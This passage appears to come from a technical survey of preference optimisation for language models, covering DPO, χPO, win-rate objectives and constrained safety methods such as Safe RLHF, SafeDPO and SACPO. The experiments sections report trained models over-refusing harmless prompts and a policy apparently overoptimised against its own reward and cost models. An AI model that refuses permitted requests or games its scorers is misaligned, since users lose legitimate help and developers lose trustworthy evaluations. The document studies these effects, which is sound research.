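In the medical example C is 1.34 for the tilted policy at β = 1, 2 for always giving A, and 5 for always refusing. For the policy with the one-in-five-billion response it is about 48 million. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality explains why this average is the right quantity to penalise:

average reward error under π ≤ √( C(π) × mean squared reward error under π_ref ).

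A reward model that is accurate on reference responses can therefore have errors up to 7,000 times larger on that policy's responses, even though the policy's KL is under 2 nats. C(π) equals 1 plus twice the χ² (chi-squared) divergence as Huang and colleagues define it, so penalising χ² directly limits how much the errors can grow.

Their method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), changes one function in DPO. Write z for π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). DPO's implicit reward is β log z, and χPO's is

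β( z + log z ).

The loss is otherwise the same, except for a cap on the margin. The new reward comes from penalising both the χ² and KL divergences with weight β. The χ² penalty restrains the policy more strongly, while the KL penalty keeps every probability positive, which the derivation needs to express the reward in terms of the policy.

DPO and χPO behave alike for common responses. In the medical example at β = 1, χPO's optimum is (0.67, 0.25, 0.09), slightly milder than DPO's (0.78, 0.17, 0.04). The two methods differ greatly for rare responses. If rewards span a range of 1 and β is 0.1, the KL optimum can multiply a response's probability by up to exp(10), or about 22,000, while χPO's optimum can multiply it by at most 11. At the same β, a reward lead of 2.8 is enough under the KL penalty alone to make the earlier response, which π_ref gives once in a trillion samples, as likely as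 its rival. Under χPO, the same lead raises its probability to about 26 in a trillion.

Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs to compete with a given policy π′ grows with C(π′), the coverage coefficient of that policy alone, a property called single-policy concentrability. Methods without this property need enough data for the worst-covered policy in the class. Huang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that DPO and PPO are among these methods, at least for linear models. They also give an example in which DPO fails at every β, because it either overoptimises or stays too close to the reference.

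The guarantee assumes that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, the pairs come from π_ref, the policy class contains χPO's optimum, and implicit rewards are bounded. It depends heavily on the last assumption because χPO's loss, like DPO's, depends only on the dataset's pairs. In the leak described above, the third response's ratio is nearly a billion. DPO's implicit reward for it is only 2.1, but χPO's is about 95 million, so any reasonable bound rules that policy out.

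The theorem is also hard to apply in practice. Its error bound contains a factor exp(2R), where R is the reward range, and this factor is about 22,000 at R = 5. Huang and colleagues regard it as intrinsic to Bradley–Terry. The best β depends on the coverage of the policy we want to match. We don't know this coverage in advance, and choosing β without it gives a bound that grows with C instead of √C. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve a single-policy guarantee when preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry, though a self-play version of χPO works under a stronger coverage condition.

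The case against the KL penalty is therefore strongest for responses that π_ref rarely gives. Song and colleagues independently conjecture that even online RLHF cannot achieve a single-policy guarantee, for the same reason. This agrees with experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score.

### Ranking accuracy

Coverage concerns responses outside the dataset, but offline training also has less effect than one might expect on responses inside it. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measures ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Ranking accuracy does not measure whether the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is higher under the policy than under the reference.

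The researchers took samples of 1,000 pairs from common preference datasets and found that most open models scored below 60%, including models trained with DPO or RLHF. On AlpacaFarm pairs, with likelihoods adjusted for length, Tülu 2 7B scored 53.2% before DPO and 53.4% after, and Zephyr 7B scored 54.5% before and 54.3% after. Without the adjustment, all these models scored about 42%, partly because preferred responses tend to be longer and longer texts have lower probabilities.

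To see how much of this the reference model explains, the paper applies the tilted policy to a single pair. If a share p of judges prefers y_w, the optimum satisfies

π*(y_w|x)/π*(y_l|x) = ( π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) × ( p/(1 − p) )^(1/β).

At β = 0.1, a 60% preference multiplies the reference policy's odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by 1.5^10, or about 58. The optimal policy still ranks the pair wrongly if π_ref favoured the rejected response by a factor of more than 58. Some ranking errors therefore remain even when the objective is fully optimised, because it balances the judges' preferences against the reference.

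Few of the errors observed would remain at the perfect optimum. AlpacaFarm has several judgements per pair, so the researchers could estimate the optimum's accuracy. For the DPO-trained Tülu and Zephyr models, the median estimate over β from 0.01 to 10 was 97% to 99%. Across all the models tested, actual accuracy fell short of the median estimate by 19 to 59 percentage points. The estimates are rough because they use four judges per pair and treat unanimity as near-certainty, but the gap is too large to be explained by this imprecision.

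DPO's training loss on a pair can fall a long way while the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. Let c be the reference model's log-odds in favour of the rejected response. The policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when its DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). At β = 0.1 and c = 10, the loss has to fall from its initial 0.693 to 0.313. At c = 50, which long responses can easily reach, it has to fall to 0.007. In experiments with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data, DPO mostly widened the margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly. In the main run, with Pythia, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs when validation loss was lowest.

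The paper extends the result to IPO. IPO's fixed target of 1/(2β) is too small to correct a pair if c exceeds it. If c is smaller, a loss of at most (1/(2β) − c)² guarantees the right order. At β = 0.1 and c = 3, the loss has to fall from 25 to 4. The researchers suggest setting each pair's target according to c. That would correct more rankings, but the optimum would no longer be the IPO policy, because the targets would cancel part of the reference model's influence.

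The results establish that DPO usually stops far from its population optimum, so the formula for that optimum predicts the trained model poorly. The researchers stress that ranking accuracy isn't a measure of quality. A policy could rank every pair in the dataset correctly and still write poor text.

### When the model cannot fit the preferences

More data and longer training cannot help if no available policy fits the preferences. In the example where the network's only input is a response's level of detail, suppose the rewards of A, B and C are −3, 1 and 0. Adding equal numbers of all three pairs now reveals that judges dislike A. At β = 1, DPO's best fit is about (0.20, 0.30, 0.50). The policy avoids the risky answer but refuses half the time. Refusals have also become more likely relative to careful answers, even though judges prefer the careful answer 73% of the time, because a policy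 based on that single number cannot rank the careful answer highest.

This is misspecification of the policy class, which Gopalan and colleagues (2026) study in DPO. According to Wills and colleagues, Gopalan and colleagues assume that Bradley–Terry holds and show that a restricted policy class can stop DPO's implicit rewards from representing the true reward. A larger network may solve this. Wills and colleagues study the complementary case, in which the preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry.

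Their main theorem splits DPO's excess loss, which is its loss minus the lowest loss any predictor could achieve, into several parts. One part shrinks as the network grows. Another is at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl, and neither a larger network nor more data reduces it. The rest comes from having a finite sample. For the 60% cycle with responses drawn uniformly, the triangle-curl part is at most 0.0137 and the excess loss is 0.0134, so the bound is nearly exact in this case.

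The bound is much less informative about preference accuracy. In the same cycle, an excess loss of 0.0134 allows accuracy to fall short by up to 16 percentage points, while the actual shortfall is under 7. The finite-sample part of the bound is looser still. With 100,000 comparisons and implicit rewards clipped to between −5 and 5, one of its terms alone is 0.086 at 95% confidence, which allows a shortfall of up to 41 points, compared with at most 50 for random guessing.

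The theorem assumes that responses are drawn independently from a common distribution, that the underlying score is smooth, and that judges are never unanimous. It needs no coverage condition because it does not cover the responses the policy generates. Its accuracy measure applies only to new pairs from the same source as the training data, so it cannot detect the likelihood displacement in the earlier example.

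### A lower loss with a lower win rate

Zhang and Ranganath argue that preference learning should aim at the win rate, the share of comparisons that the policy's responses win against some chosen opponent. They require an evaluation to rise, for a single pair of responses, with the probability that judges prefer the first, and to weight prompts and responses by how often they occur. They prove that only win rates meet both conditions, including versions that rescale the preference probabilities with an increasing function. The result applies if preference data are the only information available. A developer who also cares about safety or factual accuracy needs other measures.

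If Bradley–Terry holds, RLHF's objective is a win rate of this kind minus a KL penalty, so it improves only when the win rate rises or the KL falls. DPO's loss can fall without either happening. In the version of the medical example where judges hate A and the data compare only B with C, training minimises the DPO loss, but the win rate against the reference policy falls from 50% to 37% and the KL rises from 0 to 0.19 nats.

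Fresh responses remove only part of the mismatch. Zhang and Ranganath show that even online DPO's win rate can fall as its loss falls, because DPO optimises the log-likelihood of the judges' choices rather than the chance of winning. They extend the criticism to direct alignment methods in general, including IPO and χPO.

Their experiments give reason to doubt that reinforcement learning must do better in practice. They trained Pythia 2.8B on two dialogue datasets, using one judge model both to label the data and to measure win rates. RLHF did much worse than its theoretical optimum. On the OpenAssistant data it won 58% to 67% of comparisons with the starting model, depending on β. Replacing its learned reward with the judge's own preferences, which removes reward error, lowered that range to 44% to 54%. Across the variants of win-rate optimisation they tried, the final training loss predicted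 the win rate better than the choice of objective or β did. They used a small model and one implementation of PPO, so the numbers may not carry over to other set-ups, but the results suggest that optimisation difficulties can outweigh the theoretical advantage.

### Remedies

A common remedy is to add a likelihood term that rewards the policy for keeping good responses probable. In the example where detail is the network's only input, adding 0.2 times the negative log-likelihood of the recorded winners changes DPO's result from (0.78, 0.17, 0.04) to (0.61, 0.26, 0.13). Less probability shifts to the risky answer, but the margin between B and C reaches only a third of its intended value.

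Huang and colleagues examine a version of this remedy that keeps the reference policy's responses likely. Earlier papers had proved a single-policy guarantee for it, assuming that the policy class is convex, meaning that any mixture of two available policies is also available. Neural networks of a fixed size don't form a convex class, and Huang and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail without convexity. A likelihood term can also limit how much the policy improves. Zhang and Ranganath calculate the win rate over the original model that supervised training on the preferred responses alone achieves. It is 50% plus twice the variance in average win rate across the original model's responses, which comes to 55% in the medical example with the original rewards.

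The evidence for using fresh samples is better. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) keeps DPO's loss on the offline pairs and adds a reverse-KL penalty computed on new responses from the current policy. Those responses need no labels, so HyPO does not need a trained reward model. The researchers tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge and three runs per setting.

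| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from π_ref, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The penalty reduced the KL by 29% to 40%, and the win rate also rose. Song and colleagues note that PPO's published win rates on this task are still higher. When only the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct were trained, HyPO reached a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, DPO lowered the starting model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

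Unlabelled samples can show that the policy has changed, but not whether the change is bad. In the example where judges hate A, a KL penalty would only slow the shift towards A. Labelling a batch of the new policy's responses would quickly expose the mistake, because 78% of them would be A. This is one reason labelled on-policy rounds had an advantage in the experiments described earlier.

The easiest remedy is to stop training before the win rate declines. In the ranking experiments, the win rate of Pythia 2.8B at first rose with ranking accuracy, then declined as the weights moved further from the reference model, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still falling. Early stopping based on validation loss would therefore have ended training too late. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate, which requires generating and judging responses during training but leaves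 the offline loss unchanged.

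## What it means to constrain alignment

As the medical example showed, changing β alone may not make a policy safe enough. Constrained alignment therefore scores safety separately and requires the policy to reach a set minimum score.

### Why use two scores

A developer could instead ask judges which response is better overall and train on that single preference. Each judge would then have to decide how much harm a given amount of help is worth. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer is more helpful, while a refusal is safer. When annotators judged the two qualities separately, they agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% for one overall judgement. A policy trained with PPO on the overall judgements became more helpful, but its safety improved much less than under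 the two-score method.

An overall score also leaves unstated how much helpfulness offsets a given harm. If the score amounts to r + wg for some weight w, enough helpfulness can outweigh any finite harm, and changing w requires new judgements. With separate scores for helpfulness and safety, the developer can raise the required level of safety without relabelling the data.

The second score can measure something other than harm, and Wachi and colleagues suggest political bias, gender bias or the variety of a model's outputs. Variety is harder to include because it is a property of the whole policy rather than of a single response, so the formula for the tilted policy would have to change.

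### The constrained problem

With a safety function g and a threshold b, the problem is to

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref), subject to E[ g(x, y) ] ≥ b,

where both expectations run over prompts and over the policy's own responses. Papers that use a cost c = −g put an upper limit on the average cost instead. The KL penalty stays in the objective, so among all policies that are safe enough, the solution is the one with the best balance of reward and closeness to π_ref.

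The constraint above averages over prompts as well as responses. A developer might want something stricter, such as an average of at least b for each prompt, or a safety score of at least b for every response. The difference can be large. Suppose half of all users ask the medical question and half ask how to boil an egg, and every answer about eggs has a safety of 1. With b = 0 and β = 1, each requirement has a different best policy for the medical question:

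| Requirement | Best policy (A, B, C) | Average safety, both prompts | Average safety, medical question | Objective, medical question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over prompts | (0.78, 0.17, 0.04) | 0.17 | −0.66 | 1.55 |
| Average for each prompt | (0.39, 0.43, 0.18) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.18 |
| Every response | (0, 0.80, 0.20) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

Under the first requirement, the safe answers about eggs offset the risky medical ones, so the constraint changes nothing. A developer could therefore meet it by adding harmless prompts to the training mix. Unlike the unconstrained optimum, the constrained one depends on how common each prompt is. The second requirement prevents safe answers to one prompt from offsetting risky answers to another, but still lets the policy give the risky answer 39% of the time. Only the third excludes that answer, and meeting it removes most of the objective's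 value.

Most papers use the weakest version, an average over prompts. Dai and colleagues start with the every-response requirement but replace it with this average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every possible response is safe. Du and colleagues make the same replacement for the same reason, and Wachi and colleagues start from the average. *SafeDPO*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026; not the Kim and colleagues who studied on-policy sampling), keeps the every-response requirement. None of these four papers enforces an average for each prompt, which would need a separate multiplier for every prompt.

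Two other papers make the requirement stricter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) focuses on how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, and criticises Safe RLHF for offering no formal guarantee of this. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy run during training to satisfy the constraints, including the altered policies that some algorithms run only to collect feedback.

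### The multiplier and strong duality

The standard way to handle a constraint is to put a price on violating it. The Lagrangian adds the surplus or shortfall in safety to the objective, weighted by a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = E[ r ] − β KL(π‖π_ref) + λ( E[ g ] − b ).

For a fixed λ, this is the reverse-KL problem with r + λg as the score, so its solution is the tilted policy proportional to π_ref exp((r + λg)/β). For the medical question alone, λ = 0 gives an average safety of −0.66. The average rises with λ and reaches zero at about λ = 1.06, which gives the policy in the table's second row. A smaller λ leaves average safety below the threshold, and a larger one reduces helpfulness to add safety that the constraint doesn't require. If the unconstrained policy already meets the threshold, the correct λ is zero.

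The dual function D(λ) is the highest value of L for a given λ. A policy that meets the constraint has E[g] − b ≥ 0, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its original objective, and D(λ) is an upper bound on the objective of any safe policy. In the example, this bound is 1.55 at λ = 0, 1.18 at λ = 1.06 and 1.43 at λ = 2. The lowest bound, 1.18, equals the objective of the best safe policy. This equality is called strong duality, and it means that the λ that minimises D(λ) is the right multiplier.

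Wachi and colleagues prove strong duality under the Slater condition, which requires some policy's safety to exceed the threshold b by a positive amount ξ. They regard the condition as mild, since a policy that refuses every doubtful request is usually safe enough. In the example, always refusing has a safety of 1 and exceeds b = 0 by 1. If b were 1, only that policy would meet the threshold, so the Slater condition would fail, and no finite λ would produce the policy.

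The condition also limits how large the multiplier can be. Let π̄ be the policy that satisfies the constraint with slack ξ, and let R(π) be the objective without the safety term. Because L(π̄, λ) can't exceed D(λ), the best multiplier is at most (R(π*) − R(π̄))/ξ, where π* is the best safe policy. If π̄ always refuses, R(π̄) is −1.61 and the bound is 2.79, while the best multiplier is actually 1.06.

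These results assume the policy can be any distribution. The policies that networks of a fixed size can represent do not form a convex set, so the minimum of the dual function can be higher than the best objective that a safe network achieves.

### Why a fixed weight is not a constraint

With the right λ, optimising r + λg solves the constrained problem exactly. Wachi and colleagues warn against relying on a weight picked in advance, a mistake known as the scalarization fallacy. The weight sets how much reward a given gain in safety is worth, but the resulting level of safety depends on everything else in the problem too.

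Suppose a developer fixes the weight λ at 1.06, then retrains the reward model, and its scores double. Average safety for the medical question falls from 0 to −0.50, although λ is unchanged. Changing β, the reference policy or the mix of prompts can also change average safety.

A low β also makes the result very sensitive to the weight λ. At β = 0.1, the policy gives the risky answer 82% of the time with λ = 0.6 and 5% of the time with λ = 0.9. Without a KL penalty, no λ makes the right policy the only optimum. The best policy with an average safety of 0 gives A a third of the time and B two-thirds. But the optimal policy for the weighted problem always gives A when λ is below 2/3 and always gives B when λ is between 2/3 and 2. At λ = 2/3, every mixture of A and B scores the same. With the reverse-KL penalty, every λ has a single optimal policy, but someone still has to find the right λ.

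### Where zero lies

To find it, a developer must know whether the policy meets the threshold, which comparisons alone cannot show. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that they call B safer than A depends only on g(B) − g(A). Safety scores of (−1, 0.5, 1) for the three medical responses therefore predict the same judgements as (1, 2.5, 3). With b = 0, A is unsafe and the reference policy fails under the first set of scores, but every response and every policy passes under the second.

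As with the reward, adding a constant to all of a prompt's safety scores doesn't change the tilted policy if λ is fixed, but it can lead to the wrong λ. If the safety scores are all 0.3 too high, the policy appears to meet the threshold at λ = 0.63 instead of 1.06, and it gives the risky answer 57% of the time instead of 39%.

When the requirement is an average over prompts, only the average error in these constants matters, so errors on different prompts can cancel. The two stricter requirements need the correct constant for each prompt.

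Labels that mark individual responses as safe or unsafe can supply the zero. In the notation used here, the safety model of Dai and colleagues minimises

−log σ( g(x, y_s) − g(x, y_u) ) − log σ( s_s g(x, y_s) ) − log σ( s_u g(x, y_u) ),

where y_s is the safer response, y_u the less safe one, and each label s is +1 for safe and −1 for unsafe. The first term is the usual comparison. The other two treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary response exactly on the boundary, whose score is zero. Under this model, annotators would label a response with g = 2 safe 88% of the time.

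Dai and colleagues tested how much the labels contribute. A model trained only on comparisons correctly predicted 69.5% of safety comparisons but 55.4% of the safe or unsafe labels, which is little better than guessing because about half of the responses were unsafe. Adding the label terms raised these figures to 74.5% and 95.6%.

Requiring an average safety score of at least 0 is not a demanding standard, even when labels determine the zero point. A response scores zero if annotators would call it safe half the time, and a few very safe responses can offset many unsafe ones. For example, if 90% of responses score −1 and 10% score 9, the average is zero.

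A comparison with the reference model can replace the labels. The developer requires the policy's average safety to exceed the reference policy's by some amount δ:

E[ g ] under π − E[ g ] under π_ref ≥ δ.

Each prompt's constant appears in both averages and cancels. For the medical question, where the reference policy averages −0.15, requiring an improvement of 0.15 is the same as setting b = 0. However, this constraint guarantees only an improvement over the reference model. If that model is very unsafe, a policy that improves on it by δ can still be unsafe.

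### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues describe Safe RLHF as the first method to bring constrained reinforcement learning into RLHF. They train a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the safety comparisons and labels. PPO then trains the policy while a separate rule adjusts the multiplier. After each step, log λ changes by

α λ ( b − average safety ),

where α is a step size and the average is a running one over recent responses. When the policy is too unsafe, λ rises and the next updates give safety more weight. At λ = 1 and α = 0.04, a shortfall of 1 raises λ by about 4% in one step.

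The implementation differs slightly from the constrained problem above. It divides the combined score by 1 + λ but leaves the penalty weight at β, so the score approaches g alone as λ grows. The policy therefore can't become safer than π_ref tilted by exp(g/β), however large λ is. In the medical example, this caps average safety at 0.50 when β = 1, although always refusing would reach 1. At β = 0.1, which Dai and colleagues used, the cap is above 0.99 and hardly matters.

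Seventy annotators, chosen from about 200 candidates, labelled the data. They marked a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and for safety. Annotation cost about $70,000. Later papers often use PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs with the same kinds of labels.

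Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, and ran three rounds of data collection and training. They set b = 0 in the first round and b = 3 in the second and third. Before each of the last two rounds, researchers searched for prompts that would make the latest model misbehave. On the evaluation prompts, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human judges rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for safety, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

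These results show that the whole procedure worked on a small model of its time, but they don't isolate the effect of the constraint. Each round added new data and prompts and used the previous round's model as the reference, so the penalty did not hold the final model close to the original.

The more direct test compared Safe RLHF, which adjusts the multiplier λ during training, with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 also did worse than Safe RLHF. This supports adjusting λ in practice, since a developer doesn't know the right value in advance. But the comparison can't show that every fixed weight is worse, because under strong duality the best multiplier is itself a fixed weight with the same optimum, and the experiment tried only a few values in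 the useful range.

Safe RLHF's scores also depend heavily on which model does the scoring. In *SafeDPO*, Kim and colleagues evaluated Safe RLHF with public reward and cost models that closely resemble the ones used to train it. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 10, Safe RLHF scored 10 and SafeDPO scored 1.3. With a different pair of scoring models and a differently anchored scale, the scores were 4.2 and 4.6. Safe RLHF seems to have been overoptimised against the models used in its training.

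*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that existing Safe RLHF methods have only experimental support. It proposes two algorithms that need no reward model and proves that they converge to the global optimum. The algorithms also treat a conversation as a continuing sequence of interactions, whereas Safe RLHF was designed for single replies.

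### SafeDPO's hard constraint

SafeDPO drops the average and gives every unsafe response probability zero. Kim and colleagues define a new reward that equals r for safe responses and minus infinity for unsafe ones. Its tilted policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x) if y is safe, and 0 otherwise,

where Z(x) now sums over safe responses only. In the medical example at β = 1, this gives B 80% of the probability and C 20%. The formula needs neither a multiplier nor the size of g, because only the safe or unsafe label matters.

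The derivation assumes that π_ref gives safe responses at least a fixed probability δ > 0 on every prompt, that rewards are bounded, that helpfulness judgements follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the labels are correct. To avoid infinities, Kim and colleagues subtract a finite penalty from the reward of each unsafe response and prove that the optimum approaches π* as the penalty grows. In the medical example, a penalty of 5.9 is enough to bring the probability of the risky answer below 1%.

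SafeDPO reaches this target by changing the data and then applying the DPO loss:

- If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places, so the safe one becomes the winner.
- If both responses are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

In the medical example, B and C now always beat A, even though judges found A more helpful than B in 73% of comparisons. The comparisons between B and C stay the same. DPO drives the probability of a response that loses every comparison towards zero. SafeDPO depends on this behaviour, which IPO was designed to prevent.

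The choice of loss matters more than Kim and colleagues suggest. They write that the same changes to the data give other direct methods the same guarantees, and they leave an IPO version to future work. But IPO has a finite target for each margin, so it would not exclude unsafe responses. With μ = π_ref and β = 1, it would still give the risky answer 38% of the time on the reordered data.

### The safety margin

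SafeDPO's one extra hyperparameter, Δ, strengthens the push against unsafe responses. For a pair with one safe and one unsafe response, the loss becomes

−log σ( r̂(x, y_safe) − r̂(x, y_unsafe) − Δ ),

where r̂ is DPO's implicit reward. Pairs of safe responses keep the ordinary loss. At Δ = 10, a mixed pair's weight in the gradient starts near 1 instead of 0.5, and falls to 0.5 only when the safe response leads by 10 in implicit reward. At β = 0.1, that is a difference of 100 in log-ratio.

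Kim and colleagues prove that the margin Δ doesn't change the optimum, because unsafe responses already have zero probability there. In practice, training stops before those probabilities reach zero, so Δ controls how far they fall. The model became less helpful at Δ = 50, and Kim and colleagues recommend values up to about 10.

### SafeDPO's experiments

The main experiments fine-tuned a reproduction of Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K with β = 0.1 and Δ = 10. The table compares SafeDPO with the supervised model it started from, DPO trained on either set of preferences, Safe RLHF, and SACPO, the stepwise method of Wachi and colleagues. A reward model scored helpfulness, scaled so that the supervised model scores 0 and DPO trained on helpfulness scores 10. The last two columns come from XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts.

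| Method | Helpfulness | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | Safe on unsafe prompts, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0 | 45.5% | 53.0% | not tested | not tested |
| DPO, helpfulness | 10 | 37.6% | 43.4% | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, safety | 0.5 | 75.7% | 83.8% | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.2 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.8 | 89.6% | 96.1% | 2.4% | 86.0% |
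| SafeDPO | 4.6 | 96.9% | 100% | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO was the safest method in every test. It took about 23 minutes to train, while Safe RLHF and its two scoring models took nearly 10 hours. For models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the cost model classified between 95.5% and 97.9% of SafeDPO's responses as safe.

These figures do not show that the hard constraint holds. The cost model still classified about 3% of responses as unsafe, and even finding no unsafe responses on 200 unsafe prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. The comparison was also uneven, because Kim and colleagues reduced Safe RLHF's batch size to fit their hardware and used published SACPO models instead of training their own.

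SafeDPO also over-refused more often, fully or partly refusing 31 of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the hard constraint, but the exact optimum would not refuse a harmless question when judges preferred a safe answer to a refusal. The network more likely generalises too broadly from the unsafe prompts in its training data, and a large Δ could make that worse.

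Human judges gave SafeDPO a much smaller advantage over Safe RLHF. Five annotators labelled two responses from each model to 100 test questions. They rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe and 49.9% helpful, against 93.2% and 49.7% for Safe RLHF. They rated only 43% of the supervised model's responses safe, but 86.8% helpful. These annotators were told to count a harmful answer as helpful if it did what the user asked, whereas annotators of the training data often rated a safe redirection as more helpful. GPT-4 also tended to mark harmful answers as unhelpful. Some of SafeDPO's apparent helpfulness therefore comes from counting its safety twice. When Kim and colleagues kept only pairs in which both responses were safe, GPT-5.1 still preferred SafeDPO's response over Safe RLHF's 60% of the time.

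The reordering contributed more than the margin. SafeDPO was already very safe without a margin (Δ = 0), while adding a margin of 10 to DPO trained on helpfulness raised its share of safe responses only from 38.6% to 51.6%. Kim and colleagues call the margin's effect on other DPO variants modest, but it raised the share from 76.8% to 93.9% for DPO trained on safety preferences, close to SafeDPO's 97.2% in the same comparison.

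### Does reordering waste safety information?

Du and colleagues object that SafeDPO learns about cost inefficiently, and report that their own method, which trains directly on safety comparisons, performs significantly better. SafeDPO's reordering rule would discard the 44% of pairs in the first round of Safe RLHF's data that contained two unsafe responses. If an unsafe response appears only in such pairs, nothing in the loss lowers its probability. A cost model could still learn from both responses' safety labels and from which response was worse.

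SafeDPO also treats a mildly unsafe response and a dangerous one alike. This makes no difference at the exact optimum, where both have zero probability. But a trained network still produces some unsafe responses, and SafeDPO's labels don't distinguish the more harmful ones. Its high share of safe responses suggests that labels alone are enough to learn the boundary between safe and unsafe responses on this dataset, but that measure counts every failure equally.

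The two methods also constrain different things. Du and colleagues list SafeDPO among the methods that constrain average cost, but the version published at ICLR 2026 constrains every response. A method with an average constraint can allow some unsafe responses in exchange for helpfulness, so a fair test must compare the two at the same level of safety.

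## Aligning for reward first and safety second

Safe RLHF trains for helpfulness and safety at the same time. Wachi and colleagues showed at NeurIPS 2024 that a developer can train for them one at a time. Their method, stepwise alignment for constrained policy optimisation (SACPO), trains the model for helpfulness alone, then uses the result as the reference policy and trains for safety alone. Each step can use a simple loss such as DPO's. In theory, the final model is exactly the best safe policy if each step reaches its optimum and the developer uses the right multiplier λ.

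### One tilt in two steps

For a fixed λ, the best policy is proportional to π_ref exp((r + λg)/β). The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so

π_ref(y|x) exp( (r(x, y) + λg(x, y))/β ) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) × exp( λg(x, y)/β ).

Dividing π_ref exp(r/β) by its sum, Z_r(x), gives the reward-aligned policy π_r, which is the optimum of training for helpfulness alone. The best policy is therefore

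π*(y|x) = π_r(y|x) exp( λg(x, y)/β ) / Y(x),

where Y(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the central theorem of Wachi and colleagues. Because of strong duality, π* solves the constrained problem when λ is the optimal multiplier.

The formula is itself a tilted policy, with π_r as the reference, g as the score and β/λ as the penalty weight. The safety step is therefore ordinary preference optimisation. With DPO, its loss is

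L(π) = −E[ log σ( (β/λ) log( π(y_s|x)/π_r(y_s|x) ) − (β/λ) log( π(y_u|x)/π_r(y_u|x) ) ) ],

where y_s is the safer response in a pair and y_u the less safe one. The original reference policy has dropped out, so the safety step needs only π_r and the copy in training. A larger λ means a smaller penalty weight, which lets the policy move further from π_r.

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so a developer can also train for safety first. The penalty weights stay with their scores: β/λ for safety and β for helpfulness, whichever comes first. For the medical question with β = 1 and b = 0, the right multiplier is about 1.06, and the two routes look like this:

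| Response | π_ref | Reward step | Then safety step | Safety step | Then reward step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full but risky | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| B, careful | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| C, refusal | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Average safety | −0.15 | −0.66 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.00 |

The safety step multiplies the probability of A by 0.35, B by 1.70 and C by 2.89, then renormalises. Applying the two steps in either order gives the same final policy, but the intermediate policies are very different. The reward step alone leaves the model less safe than it was at the start, while the safety step alone makes it refuse almost half the time. This difference matters if training stops early or anyone uses the intermediate model.

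The argument extends to several safety functions, each with its own multiplier and its own step, and the order of the steps still doesn't matter. Resetting the reference policy between rounds was a problem earlier because it repeatedly tilted the policy by the same reward. Here each step tilts it by a different score, so the accumulation is intended.

Because the steps are separate, the helpfulness and safety datasets can also have different prompts and different kinds of labels. According to Wachi and colleagues, MODPO and C-DPO, two earlier extensions of DPO to several objectives, need helpfulness and safety judgements on the same responses and must use the same algorithm for each objective. A SACPO developer can test the model after each step. If the safety step goes wrong, the developer has to repeat only that step, but changing the reward step means repeating both.

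### Why any aligned model can come first

The theorem compares only the optimal policies. The following derivation goes further and compares the objectives at every policy. From the formula for π_r,

log( π(y|x)/π_r(y|x) ) = log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β + log Z_r(x).

Multiplying by β and averaging over the responses of any policy π gives

β KL(π‖π_r) = β KL(π‖π_ref) − E[ r(x, y) ] + β log Z_r(x).

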